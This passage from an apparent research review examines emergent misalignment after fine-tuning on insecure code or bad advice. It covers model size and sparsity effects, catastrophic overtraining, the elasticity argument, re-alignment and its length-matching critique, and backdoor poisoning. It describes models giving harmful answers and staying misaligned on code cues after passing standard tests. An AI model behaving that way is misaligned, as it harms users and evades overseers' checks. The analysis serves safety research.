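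Early stopping also failed when the training data resembled the test. In models trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared after only about 39% of the total drop in training loss, on average, and no model could reach 90% of the drop without becoming misaligned. Truthfulness was damaged later in training, and stopping early avoided this in four of six cases while keeping at least 90% of the drop in loss.

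OpenAI doesn't give customers copies of GPT-4o from partway through fine-tuning, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Counting parameters is harder for a mixture-of-experts model, which divides some of its layers into sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. A sparser model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token.

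*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* compares GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B after fine-tuning on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models showed less emergent misalignment, possibly because different prompts share fewer of their parameters. A prompt's gradient is zero for any expert it doesn't use, so under the linear approximation, training on one prompt should affect another less if they use different experts. But the three models come from different developers and differ in more than sparsity, so the comparison doesn't establish that sparsity caused the result.

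Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, compared four ordinary (dense) models with four mixture-of-experts models from the same developers. They fine-tuned each model on mathematics and measured how often it gave harmful answers to harmful requests. This tests whether harmless data weakens refusals, which is different from emergent misalignment. The table gives the average change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

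| Fine-tuning data | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculations | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| MATH500 problems | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| Grade-school word problems | +6.5 | +3.6 |
| Word problems with longer, careful reasoning | −2.9 | +6.4 |
| Word problems with longer reasoning that takes shortcuts | +12.9 | +16.8 |

The mixture-of-experts models were harmed less than the dense models on the first three datasets and more on the two with longer reasoning. Mixtral accounts for much of the reversal, with increases of 29 and 36 points on those two. Without Mixtral and its dense counterpart, the mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense models on the shortcut data (+10.5 against +14.6) but still slightly worse on the careful reasoning (−1.1 against −3.8). Sparsity may give some protection, but not reliably.

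### What else could produce a size trend

Learning rates also complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, but Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need lower rates to train stably. The same rate may therefore have been more aggressive for the larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein instead chose a rate for each model by rules of thumb. Since lowering the rate removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's misalignment, moderate errors in those rules could create or hide a size trend. Repeating both studies at several learning rates, and comparing models at equal in-domain performance, would help show whether larger models change more easily.

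Total parameters may also be the wrong measure of size. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, according to their developers. These are the only two open models with consistent misalignment, and they use fewer parameters per token than the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The misalignment could therefore be related to larger total size, smaller active size or sparsity.

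Initial alignment is less of a problem for the insecure-code result. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50), so the first correlation probably reflects sensitivity to any fine-tuning.

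Models also differ in how much pretraining they have had. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that larger models gained clearly more than smaller ones from later training only after long pretraining, and that otherwise smaller models could do better. Domingues and colleagues studied eight models and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed.

The table gives the direction of each result and how much confidence it deserves.

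| Outcome | Evidence | Direction as models grow | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning in pretraining | Kaplan and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Fewer examples needed | High |
| Speed of learning a withheld skill | Marosi and Antal | Lower relative cost for single skills, no trend for whole subjects | Moderate |
| Damage from a fixed dose in fine-tuning | Bowen and colleagues | More damage, except in Gemma 2 | Moderate |
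| Poison needed for a backdoor in pretraining | Souly and colleagues | Little change up to 13 billion parameters | Moderate for the gibberish backdoor, low for others |
| Spread from insecure code | *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | More spread, mainly above 200 billion parameters | Low |
| Spread at equal in-domain learning | Mukherjee and colleagues | Similar from 7 to 14 billion parameters | Low |
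| Effect of greater sparsity | *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*; Yan and colleagues | Less emergent misalignment, mixed effect on refusals | Low |

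## Longer pretraining and how readily changes are undone

Longer pretraining improves a language model, but it can also make the model easier to damage with later fine-tuning, at least when the model is small. It may also make fine-tuned behavior easier to undo. Both effects could occur because a weight change of a given size alters the model's output more after longer pretraining.

### When more pretraining gives a worse assistant

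Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call the first effect catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did no better than one with half as much pretraining.

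The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters showed no decline at 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, the larger model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens, which the experiments did not test.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. As pretraining lengthened, perplexity after the noise first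 fell, because the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, and then rose, because the growth in sensitivity outweighed the improvement. The rise began earlier when the noise was larger.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower rate reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. Even with the best rate for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets.

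### Why learning more features adds sensitivity

Springer and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first, and stores a feature of strength σ as the product of two weights of about √σ each. Before it learns a feature, both weights are near zero, so noise in one is multiplied by almost nothing and has little effect on the output. Once it has learned the feature, noise in either weight changes the output.

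Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ². If every weight then receives noise of variance γ², in a network with d inputs and d outputs, the feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while learning a feature of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The network learns weak features last, so extra pretraining eventually raises the loss if noise is added afterward.

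Fine-tuning has a similar effect when the new task uses the same features at different strengths. If a feature has strength 1 in pretraining and the new task needs strength 3, learning the feature during pretraining lowers the pretraining loss by 1, but fine-tuning then raises that loss by (3 − 1)² = 4. A network that had never learned the feature would avoid this increase, because a feature whose two weights are zero stays at zero during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues say overtraining is inevitable in this setting only if fine-tuning doesn't penalize moving the weights and the new task needs some features to be much stronger than pretraining made them.

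### Token count or learning rate

Later studies reproduced the decline but disagree about how far the number of tokens causes it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a team that includes three authors of the original study, again found that standard pretraining made small models more fragile as the token count grew. They approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

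rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

where curvature is how sharply the pretraining loss bends in the direction of the move. They also pretrained models with a method that seeks flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. They then compared models with 60 million parameters that had learned a coding dataset equally well. Fine-tuning had raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 after the flatter pretraining and by 0.5 after the standard kind.

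Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the growing fragility to the falling learning rate. If the loss for one weight w is ½hw², a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. When the curvature h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore raises the limit on curvature from 200 to 2,000. The exact limit may not apply to large language models, which use more complicated optimizers.

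Rofin and colleagues tested this idea on two models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They note that this evidence is correlational.

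The small models that Springer and colleagues trained all ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in final rates can't explain why longer pretraining made them more sensitive. But a longer run with a gradually falling rate takes more steps at low rates, which could give curvature more time to grow. A better test would be to pretrain models for different numbers of steps at one constant rate, then lower the rate over the same number of steps for each.

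The way a developer begins fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B when fine-tuning began abruptly. The decline shrank or disappeared when training moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or when some pretraining text remained in the training data. On one instruction dataset, the final checkpoint, which had the most pretraining, gave the best result. Longer pretraining therefore doesn't have to produce a worse assistant, even in a model that shows this decline under ordinary fine-tuning.

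*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make language models less stable under small disturbances during fine-tuning, which gives some independent support for the underlying sensitivity.

### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the second effect elasticity, a tendency to return to pretrained behavior under further fine-tuning. They start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns a token probability p, a program can encode the token in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress all its data perfectly, and training favors the larger datasets.

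Suppose a developer trains a model on a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and a very small third set. According to the theorem of Ji and colleagues, as the third set grows, compression of the alignment set worsens about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining set, where k is how many times larger the pretraining set is. They compare the two sets to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

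A simpler argument gives the same ratio. When a model minimizes its total loss on both datasets, any small change to its weights satisfies

(size of large set × change in its average loss) + (size of small set × change in its average loss) ≈ 0

If k is 1,000, a weight change that raises the average loss on the alignment set by 0.1 lowers it on the pretraining set by 0.0001. Behavior learned from the smaller alignment set is therefore much easier to change.

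However, this argument implies a different direction of change than the theorem does. According to the theorem, compression gets worse on both datasets. But if a small weight change did that, the opposite change would improve both, so the model would not have been at its optimum. The proof omits a term that, for the pretraining set, is as large as the result itself. When that term is included and the three datasets are independent, as Ji and colleagues assume, the model gets slightly worse on the pretraining set and better on the alignment set, because the third set dilutes the influence of the largest one. So the mathematics doesn't establish that models generally move back toward pretraining, and whether one does depends on the new data.

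The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. Developers use them in sequence, so fine-tuning can leave the weights close to the optimum for the alignment data alone. Small changes to the weights would then barely affect the alignment loss and could affect the pretraining loss more. Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is a different assumption, that the probabilities in each dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

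### Fine-tuning forward and backward

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three successive checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict. Comparing how well a third model predicts each set of answers would help rule this out.

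In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behavior, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the first behavior scored higher on it initially, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer. Scores also fell faster at first and then more slowly for larger Qwen models and for later checkpoints of TinyLlama, which has about 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The pattern also appeared when they trained models on the opposite behavior first.

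A tendency to return to pretrained behavior explains a fast fall that later slows down. It doesn't explain why the models that were initially best ended up worst, since models returning to the same starting point should become more alike but keep their ranking. The trend with size could also arise because larger models generally need fewer examples to learn anything, including the opposite behavior.

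Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose an explanation of rebound that doesn't involve pretraining. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the training answer and lowers the probability of the tokens the model currently predicts. If the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, those tokens lose the most probability.

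For a one-token answer, suppose a model gives good answers with probability s, spread evenly over m tokens, and bad answers with probability 1 − s, spread evenly over n tokens. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force on good behavior is

−s/m + (1 − s)/n

With five tokens of each kind, the force is −0.16 when 90% of answers are good and +0.16 when 10% are. If the good answers all use a single token, such as the start of a fixed refusal, the force is −0.88 when 90% of answers are good. The theory therefore predicts that a strongly misaligned model also rebounds, and that training on less varied answers makes a behavior easier to reverse. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with both predictions. The theory applies to small steps and assumes that the relative similarities between training examples stay roughly stable.

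### How both findings can hold

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to disturb and also strengthen its return to pretrained behavior, because high curvature would produce both effects. Suppose the pretraining loss is ½hw² for a single weight w, and fine-tuning moves w from 0 to 0.5. The developer then returns to pretraining text with a learning rate of 0.05. The table shows the results for two values of the curvature h.

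| | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in pretraining loss from fine-tuning | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Slope pulling w back | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of the move left after 10 steps on pretraining text | 60% | 11% |

With the higher curvature, the same change to the weights does four times as much damage, and training on pretraining text also reverses it faster. Further training has this reversing effect only while its data resemble the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues instead trained their models on the opposite behavior, so their results may reflect sensitivity to any consistent data more than a return to pretraining. TinyLlama's later checkpoints had about as many tokens per parameter as the OLMo-1B checkpoints that became fragile, so greater sensitivity could explain both sets of results.

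### Undoing emergent misalignment

A small amount of fine-tuning can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

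The reversal was less complete in other tests. On a wider set of misaligned behaviors, all the rates fell, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while training on the original subject undoes more of the first change. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

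The earlier linear example, in which any two prompts had a similarity of 1%, roughly predicts that 120 examples can undo the effect of 6,000. Training on 6,000 bad examples raises the score on a new prompt from 0 to 0.98. If the model then fits 120 good examples exactly, the score falls to 0.44. If answers turn harmful only above a score of about 0.5, most of the measured misalignment disappears. Mixing the same 120 examples into the original data would have lowered the score only to 0.96, because the model would have had to fit the bad examples at the same time.

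Here, 120 bad examples would also have moved the original model from 0 to 0.55, so undoing the change is no easier than making it. The 6,000 examples were far more than the change required. The re-aligned model is closer to misalignment than the original was, and another 120 bad examples would move it from 0.44 to 0.75.

Huang and colleagues report a related effect for safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment. Even after other training has weakened a behavior, models relearn it faster than they first learned it. A developer who tests only the model's current behavior would miss this faster relearning.

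### The response-length objection

*An Emergent Mirage*, from July 2026, challenges the evidence for rapid re-alignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice barely brought it back.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model's apparent resistance to a second round of misalignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign it again. The paper's abstract also reports that rapid re-alignment largely disappeared. The detailed results don't clearly support this, because the caption of the plot made after the correction still describes re-alignment.

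Answer length could matter, partly because 40 long answers contain more tokens, and so provide more training, than 40 short ones. A model could also learn to associate long answers with caution and short answers with risk. It might then seem safe whenever a test question led it to give a long answer.

The objection weakens any estimate of how many examples re-alignment takes, but it doesn't refute the OpenAI result. Secure code doesn't teach a model to write long, careful advice, so this association is less likely to explain that result. Differences in length between secure and insecure code could still have affected how quickly the model re-aligned. Repeating the experiment with matched lengths would show whether they did.

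Results also vary when a model is repeatedly changed and changed back. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 to give unsafe answers and then trained it back toward safe ones, for five rounds. Even when both directions used the same dataset, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the model did not return to its earlier behavior. After each round of harmful training it was less unsafe than after the previous one, and after each round of repair it was more unsafe, until the two levels converged. So a model that returns quickly in one round can't necessarily be moved back and forth indefinitely.

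### What easy reversal is evidence of

A few hundred consistent examples can move a model a long way toward a new behavior or back again. Easy reversal therefore doesn't show by itself that the original change was shallow and left the old behavior largely intact, or that the new disposition was so fragile that almost any further training would remove it.

Researchers would have to remove emergent misalignment with neutral data to show that it is fragile. Correct health advice is unrelated to code, but it isn't neutral, because training on helpful answers counteracts a general tendency to give harmful ones. Backdoors usually fade slowly under unrelated clean training and much faster under training against the behavior itself. There is better evidence that refusals of harmful requests are fragile, since training on 100 ordinary instructions badly weakened them in one Llama model.

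The evidence that some harmful behavior remains after repair is stronger. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but even after all 10,000 examples they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code, which made it resemble the original training data.
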